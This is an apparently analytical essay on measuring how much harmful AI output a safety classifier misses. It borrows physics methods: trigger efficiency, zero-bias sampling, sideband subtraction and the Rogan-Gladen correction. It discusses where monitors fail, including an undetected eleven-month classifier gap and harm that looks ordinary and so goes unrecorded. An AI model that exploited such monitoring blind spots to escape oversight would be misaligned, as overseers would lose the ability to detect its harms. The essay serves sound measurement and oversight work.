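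Physicists use simulation to estimate how many decays occur outside the stated region. If they count 30,000 decays in the region, after corrections, and the simulation places 60% of all such decays there, they estimate 50,000 in total. The 60% comes from theory, and the data can't confirm it directly. But the same theory predicts how the decays are distributed within the region, where a mistake would show up, and many other experiments have tested it. Physicists must also understand the detector well. Lendermann and colleagues warn that experiments usually need several years of data before they can rely on a simulation for the efficiency of a combination of triggers.

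An AI company has no such theory. It would need a tested model that predicted the amount of the third kind of harm from the amounts of the other two.

### Particles that ordinary triggers miss

Simulation is less helpful when physicists look for particles that no established theory predicts. Some theories of dark matter, for example, include long-lived particles that would travel a visible distance through the detector before decaying. CMS triggers are generally designed for particles that decay where the protons collide, because searching for tracks that could start anywhere takes much more computing. *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) therefore calls the standard methods "usually inadequate" for these particles.

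Standard triggers catch some long-lived particles. According to *Triggering long-lived particles in HL-LHC and the challenges in the first stage* (2020), they can select an event if the collision also produced energetic ordinary particles, or if the long-lived particle is very heavy and decays into quarks or gluons. Lighter particles are harder to catch. Triggers that aren't aimed at a specific signal need high momentum thresholds to keep the data rate down (*Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection*, 2025), and these thresholds exclude most low-energy new particles.

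Physicists found this blind spot by simulating how the triggers would handle hypothetical particles of this kind. Before the first collisions at the LHC, *Search for long-lived particles in ATLAS and CMS* (2008) reported a simulation of Higgs bosons that decay into long-lived particles. New triggers designed for these decays accepted 15.7% of the simulated events, and adding all the other ATLAS triggers raised this to only 18.5%. *Review of opportunities for new long-lived particle triggers in Run 3* (2021) still found many important kinds of signal unexplored.

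CMS now has a set of triggers for long-lived particles, each covering a different part of the detector. Some look for tracks that start away from the collision point, some for energy that arrives late, and some for showers of particles in the muon chambers. CMS also looks for particles that might get stuck in the detector's steel and decay later, using a trigger that is active only when no protons are crossing. This trigger records about seven events a second, mostly muons from cosmic rays.

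The CMS physicists give the efficiency of most of these triggers as a share of the decays in a particular part of the detector. In one simulated model, the shower trigger at the ends of the detector accepts about 10% of decays in the innermost ring of muon chambers and about 60% in the other rings. These figures don't include particles that decay elsewhere.

Someone had to think of each of these signals before anyone could build a trigger for it, so CMS has added two triggers that look for anything unusual. One, AXOL1TL, is a neural network that compresses a description of each event into a few numbers and then reconstructs the description from them. Physicists train it on events recorded at random, nearly all of which are ordinary, so it reconstructs ordinary events well and strange ones badly. The 2025 version keeps an event if the reconstruction error is large enough. The other, CICADA,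 treats the energy deposits in the calorimeter as a small image and scores how unusual it is. According to Vami, the two triggers selected more than four billion events in 2024. Events that no other trigger had selected added less than 1% to the rate of the first stage. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) describes GELATO, a similar trigger that ATLAS has developed.

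These triggers shrink the zero-efficiency region but don't eliminate it. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) points out that the approach assumes new physics looks different from the ordinary background. If a new particle produced ordinary-looking events, the trigger would give them low scores and discard them. Physicists also can't measure the efficiency for a signal nobody has imagined. *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026* (2026) compares AXOL1TL with a conventional trigger on a set of specific hypothetical signals.

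An AI company could likewise train a detector on a random sample of its traffic and keep the most unusual conversations. It would probably find some harm its classifier misses. But harmful outputs that look ordinary would still go unrecorded, and the company wouldn't know how many there were.

### Restricted claims about AI outputs

The company could also follow the physicists and report its 0.09% as a rate of explicit and indirect harm only, but this claim is less useful than the equivalent one in physics.

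One reason is that the region is harder to define. Physicists define theirs by quantities such as mass, momentum and angle, which don't depend on the trigger, so anyone with a new theory can calculate how many events it predicts in the region and compare this with the measurement. An AI company could define its region by topic and severity, as in the rubrics of Yin and colleagues, which a grader can apply without knowing what the classifier decided. Defining it as the harm that the classifier can detect would be worse, because readers couldn't tell whether a particular harmful answer would count, and the claim would be close to circular. Even with a definition by topic and severity, the classifier may miss some types of output within a topic entirely, so the company would have to test it on many types before claiming a high efficiency for the whole region.

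Measuring only what falls inside the region is also less informative for AI harm than for physics. A measurement of jets above 1,455 GeV is a useful test of a theory even if nobody measures the jets below that threshold. People who ask how often an AI model causes harm usually want to know about all of it, and the harm outside the region may be more serious.

Even a trend within the region can mislead. Suppose that in a new version of the AI model, explicit cases fall from 6,000 to 3,000 and indirect cases stay at 3,000, but cases of the third kind rise from 1,000 to 5,000. The company would correctly report that explicit and indirect harm had fallen by a third, from 9,000 to 6,000 cases, even though total harm had risen from 10,000 to 11,000.

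A restricted claim is most useful when the rate is high, because it can then provide evidence that the model is unsafe. If 0.09% is already more harm than a regulator would accept, the regulator doesn't need to know about the third kind. A low rate within the region can provide evidence that one specific problem is rare, but it can't establish that harm in general is rare.

### A gate that flagged nothing

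It is easy to build a filter with a large zero-efficiency region by accident. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The events here are conversations with ordering mistakes rather than harmful outputs. A language model judge graded each conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether it passed.

The gate flagged none of the conversations in a batch of 100, but a human reviewer found 23 distinct defects in them. Typical problems in the study were items that appeared in the cart without the customer ordering them, and orders that didn't go through after the customer had confirmed them. No efficiency correction could have recovered the 23 defects from the gate's output, because multiplying zero flagged conversations by any weight still gives zero. Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a standard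 formula that also corrects for false flags.

The judge had often recorded the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned the cart or order confirmation. But it could score only three categories: understanding what the customer wanted, matching the brand's tone of voice, and personalisation. None of these fit the cart and order bugs, so it filed 113 of the 114 notes under tone of voice. Across the whole study, half of the 30 recurring defect patterns that reviewers confirmed were of types the judge had no category for.

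Better categories alone would not have changed the result, because the gate didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121 (32%), all because the agent hadn't responded. It was no better at detecting bad answers then than when its flag rate was zero.

Zhang and colleagues also report that automatic checks caught two of nine recurring defect patterns. Judging by the numbering, the conversations with these defects were among the 100 in which the gate flagged nothing, so the two catches probably came from a separate record of the judge's low scores.

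The samples are small. Catching none of 23 defects is compatible with an efficiency of up to about 14%, and catching two of nine with anything from 6% to 55%. A single analyst judged the 23 defects. When two people independently checked 80 other conversations from the project, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and they agreed on only eight. The conversations came from a test program, not real customers, and overrepresented situations that the gate handles badly, so the gate might catch a larger share of defects in ordinary use. But the main finding doesn't depend on the sample size, because the researchers checked the software and confirmed that a low score could not make a conversation fail.

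Gaps in safety monitoring can also go unnoticed. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks that it had previously missed. If a classifier wasn't running on some of the traffic, its efficiency there was zero, and the log would have looked the same as if no misuse had taken place. An outside review of the company's risk report offers limited protection against such gaps, because reviewers who see only that report have little chance of finding a gap the company missed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October 2026 assessment for the evaluation group METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR questioned the report's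 methodology but affirmed that the risk is low, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

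## Random samples of unflagged traffic

To learn what its classifier misses, a company can grade a random sample of unflagged conversations before deleting them. Every conversation then has a known, nonzero chance of entering the record, whatever its score, which satisfies the first two premises of the weighted sum. The company no longer has to measure efficiency on planted cases or on another detector's finds, and the sample can include any kind of harm. The other two premises, correct labels and a filter that leaves the conversations unchanged, still have to hold.

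### Zero-bias and enhanced-bias data

*Zero-bias data* are events that physicists record regardless of their content. *The ATLAS trigger system for LHC Run 3 and trigger performance* describes how ATLAS selects them. When the first-stage trigger finds an electron or photon candidate above 15 GeV, the zero-bias trigger fires exactly one turn of the ring later, after about 89 microseconds, when the same two bunches of protons cross again. The earlier collision has no influence on the later one, so the content of the recorded crossing is unbiased. Dense bunches produce more collisions and set off the first-stage trigger more often, so each pair of bunches appears in the sample in proportion to the collisions it produces. Choosing crossings at random would give sparse bunches as large a share as dense ones. ATLAS keeps about ten of these events a second, out of some 30 million crossings.

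LHCb also records a small dataset of events that don't have to pass a particular trigger. Albrecht and colleagues mention in a footnote that it has too few events to measure trigger efficiencies. LHCb selects its common B⁺ decay about ten times a second. Even if twice as many take place, that is only about one decay in 1.5 million crossings, so a million unfiltered events would contain fewer than one on average. Physicists would want thousands to measure the efficiency in narrow bins of momentum. Harmful conversations are much more common. In the running example, one unflagged conversation in about 3,200 is harmful, so random sampling can work for an AI company even though it fails at LHCb.

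Zero-bias events also contain very few energetic particles, which are what most triggers select. ATLAS therefore takes *enhanced-bias* data as well, in which interesting events have a higher, but still known, chance of entering the record. The primary description is *Trigger monitoring and rate predictions using Enhanced Bias data* (ATLAS collaboration, 2016). For about an hour, ATLAS records 300 extra events a second, or about a million in total, using five groups of first-stage triggers. Martin (2016), in *Resource usage and rate predictions in the ATLAS High Level Trigger*, lists them:

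| Group | Example of an accepted event | Rate of the triggers in the group (per second) | Recorded per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any crossing | over 500,000 | 60 |
| Low | A muon above 6 GeV | 50,000–500,000 | 60 |
| Medium | A muon above 15 GeV | 20,000–50,000 | 60 |
| Primary | A muon above 20 GeV | 100–20,000 | 110 |
| High | A jet above 400 GeV | under 100 | 10 |

An event can qualify for several groups. Let r be 1 if the event meets a group's criteria and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the group's prescale. The chance that the group does not record the event is 1 − r/p. Multiplying this over the five groups gives the chance that none of them records it, so the event weight w follows from

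1/w = 1 − (1 − r₁/p₁)(1 − r₂/p₂) … (1 − r₅/p₅)

For example, an event that qualifies for two groups with prescales of 1,000 and 50 has a 2.1% chance of being recorded, so its weight is about 48. Every crossing qualifies for the random group, so the chance is never zero. A crossing that qualifies only for the random group has a weight of roughly half a million.

Before installing a new trigger, ATLAS physicists use these data to predict how often it would fire. They have checked the weights by predicting the rates of 957 existing software triggers and comparing the predictions with the recorded rates. Martin reports that the differences were almost exactly as large as chance would produce. For a few triggers the prediction was too low, which *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* (2020) attributes partly to the choice of first-stage triggers in the sample.

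A company could run the same check, since it knows how many conversations each of its classifiers flags. In the running example, a random sample of 100,000 conversations from all ten million should include 300 flagged ones, give or take 17. If it included only 200, something would be wrong with the sampling, perhaps because it missed one product's traffic.

### Short records of many more events

Physicists can also store less about each event so that they can record more of the events they would otherwise lose. CMS calls this *data scouting*, and similar methods are called trigger-level analysis at ATLAS and "turbo" at LHCb. *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment via data scouting* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) reports that in 2018 the standard stream stored about 1,000 events a second and took up 1,000 megabytes a second. The scouting stream stored 5,000 events a second in 40 megabytes,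 because it kept just the particles and jets that the trigger software had already reconstructed. *Development of the CMS detector for the CERN LHC Run 3* (2023) reports that CMS was scouting up to 30,000 events a second by 2022. The small records allow much lower thresholds. In one search, CMS lowered the required total momentum of the jets from 800 to 410 GeV.

These events still had to pass the first-stage trigger. A newer system, which CMS has run as a demonstrator since 2024, removes that requirement too. It stores the coarse objects that the first stage calculates for every crossing, during one in every N orbits of the beam. An orbit has 3,564 consecutive slots for crossings. The record of each crossing is about 10,000 times smaller than a normal one, according to *Search for heavy long-lived charged particles with level-1 trigger scouting data* (2026).

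An AI company could keep short records of all its unflagged traffic, such as the score, length, language and topic of each conversation, but not the text. These records would not show which conversations were harmful, but they would give the size of each group, which the company needs to sample some groups more heavily than others. It could also have a model grade a random sample on the spot and keep only the verdicts. But if the company later changed its definition of harm or found a fault in the grader, it could not grade those conversations again. Physicists at CMS have the same problem with scouting data, which they can't fully reprocess because the raw signals are gone.

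### A random sample in the running example

Suppose the company grades 100,000 of its 9,970,000 unflagged conversations, chosen at random. The unflagged conversations include 3,100 harmful ones, so the sample contains about 31 on average. Each graded conversation represents 99.7 unflagged ones, which gives an estimate of 3,100 harmful unflagged conversations. Adding the 6,900 from the log gives a total of 10,000. The uncertainty is 99.7 × √31, or about 560.

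About ten of the 31 are of the third kind, and the company could count them without knowing that this kind existed. The sample also gives the classifier's efficiency as 6,900/10,000, or 69%, with an uncertainty of about 4 percentage points. It also distinguishes the two companies whose logs were identical, because Company B, with its 100,000 cases of the third kind, would find about 1,000 harmful conversations in such a sample instead of 31. Even a sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about ten harmful ones at Company B and usually none at Company A.

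### How many conversations to read

The precision depends almost entirely on how many harmful conversations turn up. A count of k has a relative uncertainty of about 1/√k, and a 95% interval extends about twice as far. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, a post about measuring violations on YouTube, accordingly recommends about 100 positive cases for an error of no more than 20%. If p is the true share and r the acceptable relative error, the necessary sample size is

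n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (r² × p)

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) calculates that estimating a share to within 20% of its true value takes 865 labels if the share is 10%, 9,508 if it is 1% and 95,941 if it is 0.1%. Halving the error takes four times as many labels.

The flagged log reduces this work. Of the 10,000 harmful conversations in the example, the company has already counted 6,900, so only the other 3,100 are uncertain. To estimate the total to within 20%, the company needs to read about 30,000 unflagged conversations as well as the 30,000 flagged ones. Without the log, it would have to read about 96,000 conversations drawn from all traffic.

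A sample often contains no harmful conversations. If the true share is p, the chance of finding none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3. So when a sample contains none, the true share is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In the running example, a sample of 1,000 would contain no harmful conversations 73% of the time. In that case, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of its unflagged traffic is harmful.

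Without a sample, the upper limit on the true rate was 99.77%, so even a limit that sounds weak is an improvement. The table shows how the limit falls if each sample contains the typical number of harmful conversations.

| Unflagged conversations read | Harmful ones found | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 99.77% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.15% |
| 100,000 | 31 | 0.11% |
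| 1,000,000 | 311 | 0.10% |

The first thousand conversations remove most of the uncertainty about the overall rate of harm, but very rare kinds of harm require much larger samples. Suppose that ten of the unflagged conversations contain detailed help with a weapon. A random sample of 100,000 would probably include none of them, in which case the company could conclude only, by the rule of three, that there were fewer than about 300. To lower that limit to ten, it would have to read three million conversations and find none.

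### Choosing conversations by score

If a company has a score that predicts where harm is likely, reading conversations at random seems wasteful. The company can instead sample high-scoring conversations more heavily and weight each harmful one it finds by the inverse of its chance of selection, as Horvitz and Thompson proposed for surveys. Statisticians call this *stratified sampling* if all conversations in the same group, or stratum, have the same chance of selection, and *importance sampling* if the chance can vary from one conversation to the next.

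Suppose that the top-scoring 1% of the unflagged traffic, 99,700 conversations, contains all 2,100 of the missed explicit and indirect cases. The other 99% contains the 1,000 cases of the third kind. The company can divide its 100,000 readings between the two groups in various ways:

| Method | Read from the top 1% | Read from the rest | Harmful ones found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
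| At random | 1,000 | 99,000 | 31 | 10,000 ± 560 |
| Equal split | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1,058 | 10,000 ± 450 |
| Best split | 12,600 | 87,400 | 274 | 10,000 ± 360 |
| Mostly high scores | 90,000 | 10,000 | 1,897 | 10,000 ± 990 |

The best split samples each group at a rate proportional to the square root of its harmful share. If a group of N conversations has a harmful share g and the company reads a fraction q of them, it finds Ngq harmful ones, each with a weight of 1/q. The sum of their squared weights, Ng/q, is what the group adds to the squared uncertainty. One more reading lowers this by about g/q². The split is best when one more reading helps equally in every group, so g/q² must be the same everywhere, which makes q proportional to √g. Liu derives the same rule for YouTube. Here the top group has 208 times the harmful share of the rest, so the company should sample it about 14 times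 as heavily, but still spend seven-eighths of its effort on the conversations that look harmless.

The gain over a random sample is modest because the score carries no information about the third kind of harm. The company has to look for those 1,000 cases among almost ten million conversations. Even if it knew the other 2,100 cases exactly and spent all 100,000 readings on the remaining conversations, the uncertainty would still be about 310. To improve the estimate substantially, the company would need a score that is higher for the third kind of harm.

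The method in the last row of the table finds 61 times as many harmful conversations as a random sample, but its uncertainty is almost twice as large. There is also a 36% chance that the 10,000 conversations read from the low-scoring group include no harmful ones. The standard formula then gives a total of 9,000 ± 15, the same wrong total that the company got by weighting its log, with an even smaller uncertainty. Applying the rule of three to the low-scoring group would prevent this mistake, because finding none in 10,000 readings is still consistent with almost 3,000 harmful conversations in that group.

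### How content platforms do it

Large platforms have used such samples for years to estimate how much content breaks their rules. They usually count views rather than posts, since one post can reach nobody or millions of people. According to Meta's *Prevalence* (2025), reviewers label a sample of views on Facebook and Instagram. For some kinds of violation, Meta samples more heavily where violations are more likely, such as in groups. It publishes the results as 95% ranges. Most AI outputs have one reader, but an AI company still has to decide whether to sample conversations, single answers or users. The three rates will differ because a long conversation gives the model more opportunities to produce harmful output.

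Pinterest has a more elaborate system, which has run daily for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the weight that determines an item's chance of selection:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views that day, s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and w sets an item's chance of selection. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect w, and with γ = 0 the score has no effect. The small constant ε keeps the chance above zero for every item that anyone viewed, even if its score is practically zero. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median, so that new content stays in the sample. A language model then labels the sampled items, and the estimate corrects for the unequal chances by giving items with a higher w a lower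 event weight.

Sampling by score as well as views raised the share of violating items in the sample 6.0-fold, 11.4-fold and 10.8-fold in three policy areas. A larger share does not guarantee a better estimate, since in the running example a 61-fold increase made the estimate worse. Dobi and colleagues also report narrower intervals, but from a simulation in which violating items nearly always had high scores and which included no equivalent of the third kind of harm.

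The choice of γ matters for the same reason. Suppose that, in the running example, the top 1% of conversations score 0.5 and the others 0.001, and that every conversation has one reader. With γ = 1, as in Pinterest's simulation, 83% of the readings would go to the top group and the uncertainty would be ± 770, larger than with a random sample. With γ = ½, which amounts to the square-root rule, it would be ± 360. Dobi and colleagues warn that a high γ can reduce precision, and their dashboards show an effective sample size so that staff notice when this happens.

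A tiny ε, such as the one in a million used in the simulation, isn't much protection either. Violating items with scores near zero would almost never enter the sample, and if one did, its weight would dominate the day's result. As a stronger safeguard, Liu recommends drawing 10% to 50% of the sample without using the score. At 10%, no item can have more than ten times the weight it would have in a plain random sample.

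Such a floor also keeps errors in earlier estimates from becoming permanent. A company will usually estimate g, the harmful share at each score, from earlier samples. If an earlier sample contained no violations in some range of low scores, the estimate there is zero, and the square-root rule assigns no readings to that range. Later samples then can't correct the estimate, even if users learn to produce violations with low scores. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless item to the counts in each group.

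By using importance sampling and correcting for the actual number of items in each score group, YouTube more than tripled the number of violations in its samples and narrowed its confidence intervals by a little over 30%. Doubling the number of labels would have narrowed them by about as much.

Reviewers also need to review the whole sample. Liu points out that if they start with the highest scores to remove bad videos quickly and don't finish, the videos left unreviewed will mostly be low-scoring. The actual chances of selection then differ from the planned ones, so an estimate that uses the planned chances may be biased.

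### Intervals when almost nothing turns up

Facebook's classifiers remove the most obvious violations, and the company wants to know how many remain. An AI company with a log of flagged outputs has a similar problem. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that had about 1,000 labels a day for each of hundreds of policies. For the rarest violations, the remaining share was between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. At one in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 items contains no violations on about nine days out of ten. Facebook therefore pooled up to 30 days of labels and, for rare violations, reported only an upper limit on the share.

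*Bootstrapping*, the method previously used to calculate limits on the violation rate, draws many new samples from the labelled items and measures how much the result varies. But if the labelled items include no violations, the new samples won't either, and the upper limit comes out as zero. Torabi and colleagues instead divided the items into groups by score and started each group with a small imaginary count of violations and harmless items, which the real labels then outweighed. They also tried a model in which neighbouring groups have similar rates.

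In simulations with a true share of 0.03%, close to that of the running example's unflagged traffic, both new methods gave reliable upper limits with about 20,000 or more labels. Bootstrapping set the limit too low too often. With 30,000 labels, the 95% interval was on average 0.04 percentage points wide, which is more than the share itself. For another policy, with a share of 0.26%, the new methods needed 50,000 labels and bootstrapping needed at least 100,000. The higher share was harder to estimate because the violation rate varied more with the score.

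Liu found a similar problem at YouTube. In an example with 1,000 labels, the calculated uncertainty was on average 40% too small when the sample from the low-risk group contained no violations. Importance sampling makes this more likely because it takes fewer items from that group. When Waymo evaluates driverless cars, it has to estimate the rates of rare events from samples whose items had unequal chances of being selected. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model for that case. An AI company that publishes a low rate should therefore say how it calculated the interval and how many harmful outputs it found in each group.

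### Recall under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that accuracy in the literal sense, the share of all items classified correctly, would be a poor choice. They ran a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments, of which about 100,000 were toxic. It caught only 33% of the toxic comments, but its accuracy was almost 95%. The classifier in the running example is 99.74% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 99.9%.

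They propose that platforms report precision and recall instead, which are purity and efficiency in the terms of the running example. They connect each to a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A false flag interferes with someone's freedom of expression, and a missed case of hate speech fails to protect someone from discrimination. They estimate recall as follows:

1. Sort the items that the system left in place by the score of a separate classifier, and divide them into groups of equal size.
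2. Label a small pilot sample from each group.
3. Distribute the remaining labels in proportion to the size of each group times the standard deviation of its labels, √(p(1 − p)). For small p, this is nearly the same as the square-root rule.
4. Estimate the number of missed violations in each group, add them up and calculate recall from the total.

On the toxic comments, the best version of this method needed about half as many labels as random sampling. A poor classifier in the first step makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people decide which items count as violations.

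Wei and colleagues then tried the first stages of the method on six Reddit forums, labelling 400 visible comments from each for personal attacks. In r/politics, 7% of the visible comments were attacks, and moderators had removed at most about 10% of all attacks. In r/legaladvice, 1.5% of the visible comments were attacks, and moderators had removed at most 84% of all attacks. Both removal figures are upper limits because the researchers lacked the text of many removed comments and counted every removal as correct.

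Their confidence intervals seem much too narrow. In r/legaladvice, 1.5% of 400 is six comments, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 3.2%, but they give 1.25% to 1.75%. With the wider range, recall in that forum would be somewhere between 70% and 93%, not 81% to 86%. The method is sound, but 400 labels are too few for the precision they report. An AI company would need far more, because harmful outputs are probably much rarer than personal attacks on Reddit. In the running example, the company would have to read about 309,000 randomly sampled unflagged conversations to estimate the missed cases to within 20%.

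### The privacy cost

Most of these platforms sample content that users have shown to others. Conversations with an AI model are more like private messages, and Meta leaves private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct out of its prevalence figures. A flag gives a company a specific reason to read a conversation, but almost all the conversations in a random sample give no such reason. In the running example, 99,969 of the 100,000 would be harmless, and some would deal with illness, money or family trouble. The company would read about 3,200 conversations for each harmful one it found. Even with the best split, it would read 365, most of them from the low-scoring group.

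One of several ways to reduce the intrusion on privacy is to read fewer conversations. Precision grows only with the square root of the sample size, while the number of people whose conversations the company reads grows in proportion to it. A sample of 10,000 would bring the upper limit down to about 0.15%, which would be enough for many purposes.

Another option is to let a model do most of the reading. Dobi and colleagues report that language models label over a million items a day at Pinterest, at about 5% of the cost of human labels, and that people check only a random subsample. Sharma and colleagues also had models screen and grade the Claude conversations they studied. Many users would probably mind this less than having a person read their messages, but the company would still be processing their conversations for a purpose they may not expect. The model's mistakes would also affect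 the estimate.

Sampling only users who consent would be the most respectful option, but people who use a model for something harmful have good reason to refuse, so the sample would have its own zero-efficiency region.

A company that already stores all conversations for 30 days can draw and grade the sample within that time and still delete the text on schedule. To check the grades later, it would have to keep the sampled text longer, but that is 1% of the unflagged traffic in the running example, and the company could first remove names and other identifying details.

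Customers with a no-retention agreement are the hardest case. If 5% of the traffic is exempt and can't be graded, the upper limit on the rate for all traffic can't fall much below 5%, however many other conversations the company reads. The company could report a rate for only the remaining 95%, as Meta does when it excludes private messages. Or it could ask these customers to let a model grade a small random share of their conversations as they pass through and store only the count of harmful ones.

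## Errors in the labels of harm

The random sample gave the right total because, under the third premise, the grader made no mistakes. Suppose instead that the grader is a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a *false-positive rate* of 0.1%. It marks 90% of harmful conversations as harmful, but also one in 1,000 harmless ones. The company has it grade both the flagged log and the sample of 100,000 unflagged conversations.

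| | Flagged log | Sample of unflagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful | 6,900 | 31 |
| Harmful and marked | 6,210 | 28 |
| Harmless but marked | 23 | 100 |
| All marked | 6,233 | 128 |
| Scaled to the whole group | 6,233 | about 12,800 |

In the log, the grader undercounts harm by about 10%. In the sample, 100 of the 128 conversations it marks as harmful are harmless, and scaling up all 128 gives 12,800 harmful unflagged conversations instead of 3,100. The company would report a total of about 19,000 instead of 10,000. The same false-positive rate causes a much larger error in the sample because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 3,200 to 1 there, compared with about 3 to 1 in the log.

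### How physicists subtract background

Physicists have the same problem with *background*, meaning events that pass every selection but aren't what they are looking for. To find B⁺ mesons that decay into a J/ψ and a kaon (a lighter particle), LHCb software combines J/ψ candidates with other tracks and calculates the mass of each combination. Real decays give a mass close to 5,279 MeV (an MeV is a thousandth of a GeV, and both are also used as units of mass). Combinations of unrelated tracks can have any mass, so a plot of the masses shows a narrow peak on top of a smooth slope.

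Nobody can tell whether a particular candidate in the peak is genuine, but physicists can estimate how many are not. Albrecht and colleagues describe the simplest method, *sideband subtraction*:

1. Define a signal window around the peak, here from 5,255 to 5,310 MeV, which is 55 MeV wide.
2. Count the candidates in two sidebands, from 5,200 to 5,245 and from 5,320 to 5,375 MeV. These are 100 MeV wide in total and contain almost nothing but background.
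3. Divide this count by 100 to get the background per MeV, and multiply by 55 to get the background in the signal window.
4. Subtract the result from the number of candidates in the window.

If the sidebands contain 2,000 candidates and the window contains 10,000, the background in the window is about 1,100, which leaves 8,900 real decays, give or take 100.

The method assumes that the background changes roughly in a straight line with mass, although some curvature is acceptable because there is a sideband on each side. Albrecht and colleagues tested it with an artificial background that falls exponentially, by more than half between 5,200 and 5,375 MeV. For that shape, the sidebands give the background in the window to within half a percent. For more complicated backgrounds, physicists fit one curve to the peak and another to the background. A third method, *sPlot*, uses a single fit to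 give each candidate a weight, but it requires the mass to be independent of the quantity being plotted. In the test, all three methods gave a trigger efficiency of 97.3%, even though this independence was only approximate.

### Looking for a sideband in AI traffic

Sidebands work because they contain almost no signal and their background is the same kind as the background under the peak. It's hard to find a group of conversations that meets both conditions.

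Conversations that score just below the classifier's threshold resemble the flagged ones, but many of them may be harmful, so subtracting them as background would remove real harm from the count. Conversations on subjects far from any harm, such as school arithmetic, are almost never harmful, but they are much easier to grade. Suppose that 80 of the 100 false marks in the sample come from 5,000 conversations on sensitive subjects, such as medicine and crime fiction, and only 20 from the other 95,000. A company that measured the false-positive rate on the easy subjects would get 0.021% instead of 0.1%. It would subtract 21 false marks instead of 100 and conclude that the sample contained about 119 harmful conversations, when it contained 31.

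Someone might find a better sideband for one narrow kind of harm. In general, though, the company will need people to label some conversations so that it can measure the grader's mistakes directly.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen gave the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which also shows that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate. Call the true rate θ, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f. The measured rate m consists of the true positives and the false ones:

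m = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (m − f) / (s − f)

In the sample, m is 0.128%, so θ is (0.128% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.031%. This is correct and brings the total back to 10,000.

ATLAS physicists use the same algebra to account for fake leptons, which are mostly jets that look like electrons or muons. *Tools for estimating fake/non-prompt lepton backgrounds with the ATLAS detector* (2022) calls this the matrix method. The physicists apply a loose selection and a strict one, and need to know what shares of the real and fake leptons in the loose selection also pass the strict one. These shares correspond to s and f. Simulation predicts the share for real leptons fairly well but is less reliable for fakes, so they usually measure the fake share in a separate set of data.

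One version of the matrix method gives every event a weight, as in the efficiency correction. For the AI grader, each marked conversation counts as +1.11 harmful conversations and each unmarked one as −0.0011. The 128 marked conversations add 142 and the 99,872 unmarked ones subtract 111, which leaves an estimate of 31 harmful conversations. Because this estimate is a small difference between two large numbers, small errors in them can change it a lot. The ATLAS paper warns that the result is sensitive to errors in the two shares and can even be negative.

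The table shows how much the estimate for the sample depends on each error rate.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated harmful conversations in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10% | 31 |
| 80% | 0.10% | 35 |
| 90% | 0.07% | 64 |
| 90% | 0.13% | −2 |

A large error in the sensitivity hardly matters, but an error of 0.03 percentage points in the false-positive rate can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. Such an error is quite possible. If the company measured the false-positive rate on 50,000 harmless conversations, it would have found about 50 false marks, give or take 7, so the rate is 0.1% ± 0.014%. Including the chance variation in the 128 marks, the corrected rate is 0.031% ± 0.020%. The estimate for all unflagged conversations is then 3,100 ± 2,000, compared with ± 560 for a perfect grader. Having the model grade all ten million conversations would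 reduce the uncertainty in the corrected rate only to about ± 0.016%, because the false-positive rate would be just as uncertain.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a medical example of the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowers this rate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that error arises because the test's false-positive rate was measured on only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

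The correction fails if s equals f, because the formula then divides by zero. Such a grader marks harmful and harmless conversations equally often, so its marks contain no information about the true rate. The result is negative whenever the measured rate is below f, and it is zero or less if the filter marks nothing, as with the gate Zhang and colleagues studied.

### Error rates that change

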